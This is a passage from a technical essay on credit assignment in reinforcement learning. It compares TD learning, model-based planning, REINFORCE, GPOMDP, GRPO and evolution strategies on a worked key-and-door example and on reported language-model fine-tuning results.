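All this assumes that the critic's input shows whether the agent has the key. If the agent sees only the step number, it arrives at "step 2" whether or not it takes the key at step 1, and the forecast there is the same. The one-step updates for taking the key and leaving it are therefore both based on $0 + V(\text{step 2})$. The two estimates may differ for a while because the agent updated them at different times, but the choice causes no systematic difference.

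More experience doesn't help. If the agent takes the key half the time, its forecast settles at 2 for every step, which is correct as an average. At the door it receives either 4 or 0, an error of 2 or −2. This error depends entirely on the choice at step 1, but the one-step rule uses it only to correct the forecast at step 12, so the choice never receives credit.

Sutton described a failure with the same structure. Suppose the bad position in his board game usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when the player reaches it from the new position. A TD learner would still lower its estimate of the new position, because it values the bad position the same wherever the player came from. Sutton thought such cases were odd and that the sequence of states would help more often than it would mislead.

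A trace can assign credit despite the missing information. With $\lambda = 1$, step 1 receives the full error from the door, along with all the noise. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the difference in credit is 1.26 instead of 4. The critic can never become accurate while the key is hidden, so the difference stays at 1.26 and the table's column for an untrained critic continues to apply.

The critic's input can also include a memory of what the agent did. "Step 2 after taking the key" and "step 2 after leaving it" are then different situations, and one-step credit works again. This is simple when the designer knows what the agent should remember. Otherwise, the agent has to learn to remember the key before it has any evidence that the key matters.

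### Predicting the world and then planning

A critic predicts only one number. A fully model-based agent learns to predict what it will observe, and what reward it will receive, after each possible action. It then plans by trying out sequences of actions in this model and comparing their predicted total rewards.

In the key task, the agent has to learn that picking up the key means holding it, that it keeps the key through the coin flips, and that the door gives 4 points to an agent with a key. It can learn these facts in any order, and the planner combines them at once. If the door later gives 10 points, the agent needs only one visit with the key to revise its estimate of the choice at step 1. The one-step Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 would need another twelve episodes. A model can also represent things the agent can't see, such as a hidden key.

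The ideal case is AIXI, which starts by giving every computable model $\nu$ of its environment a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that model, so simpler models get more weight. Its prediction is the weighted average

$$\xi(x \mid a) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x \mid a)$$

where $x$ is a sequence of observations and rewards, and $a$ the sequence of actions taken. As experience comes in, models that gave a high probability to what happened gain weight relative to the others. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the models and assuming that it will go on planning in the same way. It has no separate rule for assigning credit, because every model already contains an account of which actions lead to which rewards.

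This works only if the true environment is among the models, an assumption that Demski calls a "grain of truth". If it is, and its shortest program is 100 bits long, the weighted average always gives the observed sequence at least $2^{-100}$ times its true probability. Over AIXI's whole life, its total log loss can therefore exceed that of perfect predictions by at most 100 bits. If the true environment isn't among the models, this guarantee doesn't hold, because updating can shift weight between models but can't add a new one. An agent whose only two models were "rewards are pure chance" and "rewards depend on the last action" would never have a reason to take the key. AIXI has far more models, but none of them describes a world containing another AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable.

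Demski would prefer results that don't need this assumption and mentions two theories of learning that weaken it, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. He also complains that little can be said for AIXI's policy except that it is optimal according to AIXI's own beliefs. The 100-bit guarantee covers only predictions about actions AIXI takes, so AIXI can be wrong about keys indefinitely if it never picks one up. An agent with good enough predictions, like AIXI, doesn't need credit assignment, but AIXI provides no method for an ordinary agent to get such predictions.

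### Bias from unfinished estimates

TD learning relies on forecasts that may be wrong, which can bias what it learns. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias worse than noise because it can leave the learner with a poor policy even after unlimited experience, whereas noise means that more experience is needed. In their experiments, $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias and performed badly, although they acknowledged that other researchers had made one-step methods work on smaller control problems with careful tuning.

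A critic can also overfit its data. If it fits the latest batch so closely that every TD error becomes zero, the actor receives no feedback. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the actor first, using the old critic, and then update the critic.

The usual reply is that the bias is temporary. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that if the agent could update every state at once, using the exact average of $r + \gamma V(s')$, each round would multiply the largest error in its estimates by $\gamma$ or less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest error would fall to a tenth of its original size within 22 rounds. Sutton also proved that one-step TD learning converges on average to the correct predictions for processes that always end, if the learning rate is small enough and the learner can adjust its prediction for each state independently. A table meets the last condition, but a neural network with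 fewer weights than states doesn't.

### When the estimates diverge

Without such a table, the estimates may grow without limit. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* attribute this to a "deadly triad" of features, any two of which are safe without the third. The first is function approximation, where states share weights, so correcting one value changes others. The second is bootstrapping, the use of estimates as targets for other estimates. The third is off-policy learning, where the agent learns about one policy from the experience of another, as in Q-learning.

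A standard example needs only two states and one weight $w$. The agent estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and neither brings any reward, so both values should be zero. The TD error at the first state is $2\gamma w - w$, and the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w$$

If $\gamma$ is above 1/2, each update moves $w$ further from zero. The update adjusts the first state's estimate toward the second's, but the second's changes by twice as much. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $w$ grows more than 11,000-fold in 100 updates.

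Removing any one of the three features stops the growth. If each state has its own weight, the second state's estimate no longer moves when the first one does. If the agent waits for the true return of zero instead of using its own estimate, $w$ shrinks. If it learns from a policy that visits both states, every update from the first state comes with one from the second, which moves $w$ back toward zero by more than the first moved it away.

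The standard remedies weaken one of the features without removing it. Josiah Hanna, who taught a reinforcement learning course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in autumn 2025, lists several. The agent can add up real rewards for several steps before using an estimate. In the two-state example, two steps are enough to reach the end and get the true return. The agent can also use a larger network, so that states share less, or choose which old experiences to relearn from, so that they better match its current policy.

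Another remedy on his list is a target network, an older copy of the weights that supplies the estimates and changes only occasionally. This keeps the target fixed between refreshes, but in the two-state example it only slows the divergence. If the agent refreshes the copy every 100 updates, $w$ roughly doubles between refreshes instead of growing 11,000-fold.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad*, Van Hasselt, Doron, Strub and colleagues (2018) observed that several successful algorithms combine all three features, and took this as a sign of a gap in the theory. They studied deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate action values and learn repeatedly from stored experience. However, Hanna notes that the simplest and most practical off-policy methods with function approximation, including Q-learning, have no general proof of convergence or even stability.

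An online agent can't easily give up shared weights, bootstrapping or off-policy learning. It needs shared weights because it will rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, and it needs bootstrapping to learn before the outcome arrives. If it learned only from the policy it is currently following, it would have to discard most of its past experience whenever that policy changed.

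## Crediting every earlier action and averaging out the errors

The averaging approach avoids the problems of a wrong critic by not using one. After each episode, the agent makes every action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Most of this credit is undeserved. In the key task, ten of the eleven actions before the door have no effect, yet all eleven get credit when the door gives 4 points. But an action with no effect brings the same average return as its alternatives, so over many episodes it doesn't become more likely relative to them. Taking the key brings 4 points more than leaving it, so over many episodes the agent becomes more likely to take it.

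An agent that learns this way makes no forecasts that could mislead it. It also avoids bootstrapping and off-policy learning, two of the three parts of the deadly triad. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a paper written around 2000 on decision problems with partial observation (POMDPs), give a further reason to avoid critics, which is that even accurate value estimates can lead to a bad policy. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, an agent that always picks the action that looks best can still lose up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.1, that is almost 20 points.

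### From returns to a gradient

To climb the average return, the agent needs its slopes. Let $h$ stand for everything that happens in an episode, $P_\theta(h)$ for its probability under a policy with weights $\theta$, and $R(h)$ for its return. The average return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_h P_\theta(h)\,R(h)$$

Only $P_\theta(h)$ depends on the weights, so the slopes are $\sum_h \nabla P_\theta(h)\,R(h)$. The agent can't estimate this sum by living through episodes, because it isn't an average over them. The log-derivative identity turns it into one. The slope of a logarithm is $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, so $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, and

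$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_h P_\theta(h)\,R(h)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla \log P_\theta(h)\right]$$

The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factors: the policy's probabilities for the actions, and the environment's probabilities for everything else. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their slopes are zero, which leaves

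$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The agent can compute everything inside the brackets from its own policy and the return it receives, so it doesn't need a model of how doors or coin flips work.

Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace this technique to work from the 1960s. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for neural networks and named the resulting rule REINFORCE:

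$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $b$ is a baseline, which can be zero for now. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the average return. In a network, backpropagation computes $\nabla \log \pi$, which points towards making the chosen action more likely, and REINFORCE multiplies it by the return.

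In the key task, suppose again that the policy has a single weight, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ as the probability of taking the key. At $p = 0.5$, $\nabla \log \pi$ is 1/2 for taking the key and −1/2 for leaving it. If the agent takes the key and the flips add up to 2, the return is 6 and the push on $\theta$ is 3, towards taking the key. If it leaves the key and the flips add up to 4, the return is 4 and the push is −2, which is wrongly towards leaving it. The flips are just as likely to add up to −4, which makes the push 2, so these two errors cancel. Over all possible episodes, the push averages 1, which is the true slope, $4p(1-p)$.

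REINFORCE works much better than making random changes to $p$. The slope with respect to $p$ is 4, and an estimate of it from one episode has a standard deviation of about 7.5 with REINFORCE and 42 with random changes of 0.1. Random changes give noisier estimates because moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 alters what the agent does in only about one episode in ten. REINFORCE uses the randomness already in the policy, which makes the agent take the key in half its episodes.

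### Earlier rewards and baselines

The rule as it stands also credits actions with rewards that arrived before them. The agent can drop these rewards, because the slopes of the log-probabilities average out to zero in every state:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. By the time the agent acts at step $t$, all earlier rewards are fixed numbers. A fixed number times something that averages zero also averages zero, so these rewards contribute only noise. Without them, the gradient is

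$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $G_t$ is the undiscounted return from step $t$. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, note that the estimate typically becomes less noisy. Suppose an episode consists of two cycles of the key task. The rewards in each cycle have a variance of 14 when $p = 0.5$, of which 10 comes from the flips and 4 from the door. If the agent credits its second choice of key with both cycles, it doubles the variance for nothing. The step does assume that actions never affect past rewards, which Demski is happy to grant in *The Credit Assignment Problem*.

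The same identity lets the agent subtract any baseline $b$ from the return without changing the average update, as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the action. A baseline that was 4 after taking the key and 0 after leaving it would break this condition and erase the difference the agent is trying to learn.

Demski had assumed that without a baseline, an agent couldn't tell whether a reward was good or bad. He imagines a company that earns 100,000 in a quarter and doesn't know whether to reward or punish its chief executive. The company can pay the executive a fraction of its earnings every quarter. Some bonuses will be undeserved, but better decisions will bring larger bonuses on average.

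But a good baseline can greatly reduce the number of episodes an agent needs. Suppose every episode of the key task also gives 100 points whatever the agent does. Taking the key now pushes $\theta$ up by 52 on average, and leaving it pushes $\theta$ down by 50. The average push is still 1, but the agent needs about 10,400 episodes before its estimate of the slope is twice its standard error, compared with 10 if it first subtracts the average return of 102 from each return.

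Williams's theory applies equally to every valid baseline, so it gives no reason to prefer one. In experiments, he found that a running average of past rewards could greatly speed up learning. A running average is a simple prediction, which gives Demski's argument some support. But the averaging method doesn't depend on that prediction being right. A poor baseline slows learning, whereas a poor forecast used as a learning target can change what the agent learns.

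### How many episodes the key task takes

The number of episodes an agent needs depends on the size of the effect and the noise around it. Suppose it has seen $n$ episodes, half with the key and half without, and the flips in each episode have a total variance of $V$. The difference between the two average returns is 4, give or take a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{n/2} + \frac{V}{n/2}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

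The difference reaches two standard errors when $4 = 4\sqrt{V/n}$, which means $n = V$. At that point, the chance that the comparison points the wrong way is about one in forty. Each one-point flip adds 1 to the variance, so the number of episodes equals the number of flips:

| Coin flips per episode | Episodes needed | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 million |

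With a longer delay, the agent needs more episodes and each one takes longer, so the total number of steps grows with the square of the delay. Even with only ten 5-point flips, the agent needs 250 episodes.

With ten one-point flips, averaging compares well with learning a critic from scratch, since the one-step Q-learner needed about 24 episodes even without noise. A critic does better than averaging only once its values are roughly correct.

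If the agent updates its policy in small steps, the wrong credit can cancel over many episodes rather than within each one. Suppose the agent also chooses at step 7 whether to jump or stand still, which makes no difference. It starts with a probability of 0.5 for taking the key and for jumping, uses a step size of 0.01 and subtracts the average return. After 100 episodes, its probability of taking the key has risen to about 0.72, while its probability of jumping has typically drifted by only 0.04 in either direction.

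Large steps are riskier. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, an agent that leaves the key and gets a flip total of 6 cuts its probability of taking the key from 0.5 to 0.05. It will then take the key only about once in 21 episodes, so it will rarely see evidence of its mistake. Williams reports that one simple REINFORCE rule always has some chance of settling permanently on the worse of two actions, even though on average it always moves towards the better one. He thinks other versions probably behave the same way, but that the chance is usually "comfortably small".

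He also found REINFORCE slow, especially the episodic version. He wasn't surprised, because the episodic version spreads credit and blame evenly over everything the agent did.

### When the agent can't see the key

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent can see the key after step 1. REINFORCE multiplies the slope for the choice at step 1 by the return, which includes the door's 4 points whatever the agent observed. If the agent can't see the key, the difference is still 4, and the agent still needs about 10 episodes. One-step TD learning fails in this case, and TD learning with a trace that doesn't fade succeeds only because it uses the whole return, as REINFORCE does.

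An unseen key can still limit what the agent can do. Suppose the agent gets a reward at the door only if it turns the handle when it has the key and knocks when it doesn't. If its policy depends only on the current observation, it has to turn or knock with the same probability in both cases. Averaging can lead to the best policy of this kind, but the agent needs some record of the past to do better. Baxter and Bartlett suggest giving the policy several past observations as input.

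### Learning without episodes

Demski wasn't sure whether policy gradients require episodes. They don't, and Baxter and Bartlett had shown this almost twenty years before he wrote his essay. Their algorithm, GPOMDP, learns from a single path through the environment. It needs no model and no boundary signal, and it doesn't need to know the state. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It observes $o$, chooses an action $a$ from its policy and receives a reward $r$.
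2. It updates a trace with one entry for each weight: $z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla \log \pi(a \mid o)$.
3. It adds the reward times the trace to a running total: $\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + r z$.

After $T$ steps, $\Delta / T$ estimates how the average reward per step changes with each weight. The agent adjusts its weights in the direction of this estimate and continues from its current state. It has to store only two numbers per weight, the trace and the total.

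The parameter $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly credit fades. An action gets full credit for the reward that comes right after it, and $\beta^k$ of the credit for a reward $k$ steps later. Demski's reader suggested this scheme. Baxter and Bartlett proved that the estimate converges with probability 1 to an approximate gradient, and that this approximation approaches the true gradient as $\beta$ approaches 1.

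How close $\beta$ has to be to 1 depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the effect of the starting state takes to fade. Two copies of the environment that start in different states and follow the same policy can have different probability distributions over states after $t$ steps. Let $d(t)$ be the largest difference between these distributions over all pairs of starting states, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability for every state. The mixing time $\tau$ is the first $t$ at which $d(t)$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. If the weather is either wet or dry and has a 10 percent chance of changing each day, the mixing time is 8 days. With a 1 percent chance, it is 84 days.

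Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, summarise the trade-off:

$$\text{bias} \propto \tau(1-\beta), \qquad \text{variance} \propto \frac{1}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

The trace reaches back about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. If that is short compared with the mixing time, the agent may miss consequences that arrive late, but a long trace credits each reward to many actions that had nothing to do with it. Raising $\beta$ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the bias to a tenth but multiplies the variance by 100.

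More experience reduces the variance but not the bias. By Baxter and Bartlett's estimate, the agent needs a run on the order of $\tau/(\varepsilon^2(1-\beta)^2)$ steps to bring the random error below $\varepsilon$. To bring the bias below $\varepsilon$ as well, it must make $1-\beta$ proportional to $\varepsilon/\tau$, which raises the length of the run to the order of $\tau^3/\varepsilon^4$. If the constants stay the same, the slower weather would require more than a thousand times as much experience as the faster weather. This partly supports Demski's worry about long mixing times, although the figures come from upper bounds and a particular environment can be much easier.

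### GPOMDP on the repeating key task

The repeating key task is an easier environment. It never mixes by the definition above, because an agent that starts at the door stays permanently out of phase with one that starts at the key. GPOMDP still works because each choice of key affects only the next door, and the trace has to reach back only eleven steps. The table gives the number of cycles before the estimated gradient is twice its standard error, starting from $p = 0.5$. The agent in the last column subtracts the average reward of 1/6 from every reward.

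| $\beta$ | Share of the door's reward credited to the key | Cycles needed | Cycles needed with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% | 49 | 48 |
| 0.95 | 57% | 47 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 380 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 29,000 | 590 |

An agent that knew where each cycle began and ended would need 10. Not knowing these boundaries therefore triples the experience required at the best setting in the table, and multiplies it by thousands with a poor choice of $\beta$ and no baseline.

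The bias does no harm here because it makes the credit for the key too small without changing its sign. Baxter and colleagues point out that a small enough step is an improvement whenever the estimate lies within 90 degrees of the true gradient. But bias can also reverse the direction. Suppose leaving the key earns 2 points immediately. Taking it is still better because it earns 4, but with $\beta = 0.9$ the agent credits the key with only 1.26 points, so it learns to leave the key, and more experience only makes it more certain. To learn the right choice, it needs a $\beta$ above about 0.94.

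Demski reads fading credit as a measure of how much the agent cares about distant rewards. This reading fits the example, because an agent that valued the door's reward at 1.26 would be right to take the 2 points. Baxter and Bartlett show that the reading isn't exact in general, because a change of policy also changes how often the agent is in each situation, and the fading trace leaves out part of this effect. They therefore treat $\beta$ as a source of error in estimating the average reward. They also see the need to choose $\beta$ in advance, usually without knowing the mixing time, as a weakness of their method.

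Demski was right that the method needs something like ergodicity. The proof assumes that under every policy the agent might use, the environment settles into a single long-run pattern that doesn't depend on where the agent started. Earlier methods also needed a particular state that the agent could recognise, because they updated or reset their estimates each time the agent returned to it. Such returns may be rare, or may become rare as the policy improves, and under partial observation the agent may not notice them. GPOMDP needs no such state. However, its guarantee is little help where a mistake can't be undone, as with the door that locks for good.

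The experiments support the claim that a policy can improve without a critic. Baxter and Bartlett built a three-state problem in which a simple critic trained on the best policy's experience would recommend a worse policy. GPOMDP, which can learn from a single path, produced gradients that led to a nearly optimal policy. In later tests by Baxter and colleagues, the agent found such a policy in fewer than 100 steps when it kept its weights fixed while it estimated a gradient, then searched in that direction. It took about ten times as long when it changed its weights after every step. In a harder task, steering a puck to a target, the step-by-step version couldn't reliably find a good policy.

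### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a form of the averaging method that Shao and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and their average return serves as the baseline. With $G$ attempts that earn returns $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

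where std is the standard deviation. The update makes every action in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy.

The table shows four attempts at the key task. Their mean return is 1 and their standard deviation is about 3.6.

| Attempt | Key | Sum of flips | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
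| 1 | Taken | 2 | 6 | 1.39 |
| 2 | Taken | −4 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 3 | Left | 2 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Left | −4 | −4 | −1.39 |

Attempts 2 and 3 get credit of the wrong sign because attempt 2 took the key but had unlucky flips, and attempt 3 left it but had lucky ones. The two attempts with the key average 0.55 and the two without it average −0.55, so the group still pushes the policy towards taking the key.

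In a language model, each action is a token, which is a word or part of one, and the return is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every token in the correct attempt gets 1.73, including those in any mistake that the model later corrected. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. One model's attempts at difficult competition mathematics average about 23,000 tokens, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit.

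The group mean isn't a valid baseline in Williams's sense, because it includes the attempt's own return. By itself, this only shrinks the average update, to three quarters of its proper size in a group of four. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's returns, which puts groups with large and small spreads on the same scale, so it doesn't follow the exact gradient of the average return.

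GRPO learns only from differences in return within a group. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, each return equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The return of a single attempt always equals its own mean, so GRPO can't learn from one attempt alone.

For a fair comparison, the attempts also have to start from the same point. Suppose a model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. If it pooled attempts at both, the mean reward would be about 0.5, and a routine success on the easy problem would get as much credit as a rare success on the hard one. The errors could still cancel over many groups, but the model would again have a rough baseline and the noise that comes with it.

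Developers can give a language model the same problem as many times as they like during training, but an online agent that has walked past the key can't go back to step 1 for three more attempts. It can use a running average of its rewards as a baseline, as Williams did, but that average mixes all the situations it has been in. To get a baseline for its current situation without repeating it, the agent has to learn a critic that predicts the return based on similar past situations.

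## Comparing whole policies over repeatable trials

An online agent can't go back to the key, but its designers can often arrange for it to face the same choice again. If they divide its experience into trials and run one complete policy in each, they restore the evaluation function, and hillclimbing works again.

The approach is most attractive when feedback is scarce. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical business whose managers make millions or billions of decisions and learn only whether it goes bankrupt. They can't trace a bankruptcy to the accountant, the choice of city or the research budget. But if many companies make different decisions, good decisions will be more common among the survivors. The essay acknowledges that learning this way is extremely slow and expensive. Its advantage is that it relies on a real outcome, survival, instead of managers'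 own measures of success, which may be wrong. Selection also requires a way to copy the winners, and the essay argues that companies improve little over the decades because successful ones can't reproduce themselves.

### Single rules and complete rule sets

Work on classifier systems split into two approaches. Holland's, which credits single rules, became known as Michigan style, and De Jong and Smith's, which scores complete rule sets, became known as Pittsburgh style. A Michigan-style system improves one set of rules while using it, whereas a Pittsburgh-style system keeps many sets and breeds new ones from the best. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski compares the Michigan approach to a company that promotes good employees and fires bad ones, and the Pittsburgh approach to customers who choose between companies.

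Scoring complete sets of rules helps when the rules are useful only in combination. Suppose the door in the key task needs two keys, one from step 1 and one from step 7, and carrying each key has a 1-point penalty. Taking both gives a net gain of 2 points, taking one loses 1 point, and taking neither gives 0. If the agent takes the second key less than a quarter of the time, taking the first lowers its average score, and vice versa. An agent that rarely takes either key and credits each choice separately will learn to take neither. A Pittsburgh-style system that tries all four combinations finds that taking both is best. In a larger problem it can't try every combination, but it can preserve a good one that it finds.

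The drawback is that the system doesn't learn why a set of rules scored best. In the ordinary key task, the best set contains a rule for taking the key and ten arbitrary rules for the steps after it. Demski thinks the debate confused the choice between crediting parts and crediting wholes with the separate choice between online and offline learning. Q-learning, for example, credits single actions and works online.

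### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies apply the whole-policy approach to neural networks. The version in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, repeats three steps:

1. Draw $n$ random vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, each with one normally distributed number per weight.
2. Run a complete episode with the weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$ for each vector, and record the return $F_i$.
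3. Update the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the random changes and $\alpha$ is a step size. Each change moves the weights in its own direction, in proportion to the return it brought. Flaxman and colleagues' advertiser used the same idea, randomly changing each week's budget, but here each trial is a whole episode instead of a week.

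Suppose the policy in the key task has a single weight and takes the key when the weight is above 0. The weight starts at 0, and $\sigma$ is 1. A random change of 0.8 makes the agent take the key, and a change of −0.8 makes the agent leave it. If the coin flips add up to 2 in both episodes, the return is 6 with the key and 2 without it, so the average push is $(6 \times 0.8 - 2 \times 0.8)/2 = 1.6$, towards taking the key. Salimans and colleagues also tested changes in mirrored pairs like this one, which reduces the noise.

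### Why a longer delay adds less noise

REINFORCE makes a random choice at every step, while an evolution strategy can make all its random choices before the episode starts. Salimans and colleagues show that this difference affects the variance of the estimated gradient, which for both methods is roughly the variance of the return multiplied by a second factor. In REINFORCE, the second factor grows in proportion to $T$ because the method sums $\nabla \log \pi$ over all $T$ steps. An evolution strategy draws the weights only once, so its factor doesn't depend on $T$.

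The difference appears when one weight affects many actions, as the weights of a neural network do. Suppose the agent finds a key at step 1 and a worthless pebble at every step before the door, and a single weight controls how likely it is to pick things up. REINFORCE flips a fair coin for each object, while the evolution strategy picks up either everything or nothing in a given episode. Both methods subtract the average return, and REINFORCE also ignores rewards that came before each action. The table gives the number of episodes each method needs before the estimated slope is twice its standard error.

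| Pebbles and coin flips | Episodes with REINFORCE | Episodes with an evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 18 |
| 100 | 5,550 | 160 |
| 1,000 | about 506,000 | about 1,600 |

The evolution strategy still needs more episodes as the delay grows, because the extra coin flips make the return more variable. REINFORCE has this problem too, and it also has to average out the decisions about pebbles. But if the key had its own weight, REINFORCE would need only 10 episodes with ten flips, fewer than the evolution strategy's 18.

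Salimans and colleagues tested the prediction on the Atari game Pong by changing how often the agent chose an action. Episodes with the most frequent choices contained about four times as many decisions as those with the least frequent. The agent learned about equally fast in every case, taking around 100 updates.

### Why more weights can add noise

An evolution strategy doesn't know which of its random changes to the weights helped. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the resulting error for a score that changes in a straight line with the weights. If $G$ is the true gradient over $d$ weights and $\hat G$ is the estimate from $N$ random vectors, each tested in both directions, then

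$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat G - G\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\,\|G\|^2$$

A single weight matrix in a language model can have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 17 million weights. For a matrix this size, with $N = 30$, the error is typically about 750 times as long as the gradient.

An update this noisy can still be useful, because nearly all of the error lies in directions that don't affect the score. Of the $d+1$ in the formula, only 2 comes from error along the gradient. With $N = 30$, the movement in that direction is typically within about 25% of its correct size, no matter how many weights there are. The other errors are harmless as long as the score is flat in those directions, but they can reduce the score if it curves.

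Salimans and colleagues therefore argue that the difficulty depends on how many independent directions matter for the task, not on the number of weights. Giving a model a second copy of every input, with its own weight, doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, provided the random changes and the step size shrink to match. They got slightly better results with larger networks.

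The size of the random changes matters more in a large model, because a change of size $\sigma$ to each of $d$ weights moves the model about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In the theory presented in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), $\sigma$ must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the update to approach the true gradient as models grow. With larger changes, the update can grow without limit even for some smooth scores. In Kaya and Hashemi's experiments on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, raising $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70 to 100 percent.

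### Games and simulated robots in 2017

Salimans and colleagues first showed that the method could compete with reinforcement learning on the standard tests of the time. On 51 Atari games, it scored higher than A3C, an actor-critic method, on 23 and lower on 28. It matched A3C on most games but used 3 to 10 times as much experience. The total amount of computation was still about the same, because the method needs neither backpropagation nor a critic.

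"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" compared an evolution strategy with TRPO, a policy-gradient method, on simulated robots. The evolution strategy needed 7 to 8 times as many steps to match TRPO on a hopping task and a walking task, but fewer steps on three of the other four tasks. Its main advantage was that many processors could run trials in parallel and exchange only their returns. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. An agent with only one body can't run trials in parallel, so it can't save time this way.

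### Fine-tuning language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported that evolution strategies could search the billions of weights in a language model, which most researchers had long assumed they couldn't, and that they needed only 30 random vectors per update. The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target number and receives a reward only for the complete response. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, an actor-critic method, using the same number of training evaluations. The comparison favored reinforcement learning, since Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each of its runs but used the same settings for every evolution-strategy run.

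Sarkar and colleagues made larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL, which builds each random change to a weight matrix from two random vectors. A change to a matrix with 17 million weights therefore needs only 8,192 random numbers. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that this shortcut raises the variance by less than 0.1 percent for a matrix of that size. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained with EGGROLL reached 35 percent accuracy, compared with 23 percent for GRPO in the same time on the same hardware. Part of the advantage came from EGGROLL's lower memory use, which let the graphics processor generate 1,024 responses at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-weight model, which improved from 13 to 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 percent on the 2025 AIME. They had no GRPO result for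 that model because GRPO needed too much memory.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a broader comparison on one 4-billion-weight model. The table shows this model alongside three of the seven models from the earlier Countdown test, with accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 | Qiu and colleagues |
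| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 0.4 | 13.0 | 16.8 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.2 | 52.8 | 66.8 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 78.6 | Hoy and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 74.0 | Hoy and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 76.5 | Hoy and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B, reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 88.1 | Hoy and colleagues |

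The lead is smaller for the 4-billion-weight model and depends on how long it is trained. The model's evolution-strategy scores come from 300 updates. After 100 updates, its chemistry score was only 68.1, well below GRPO's.

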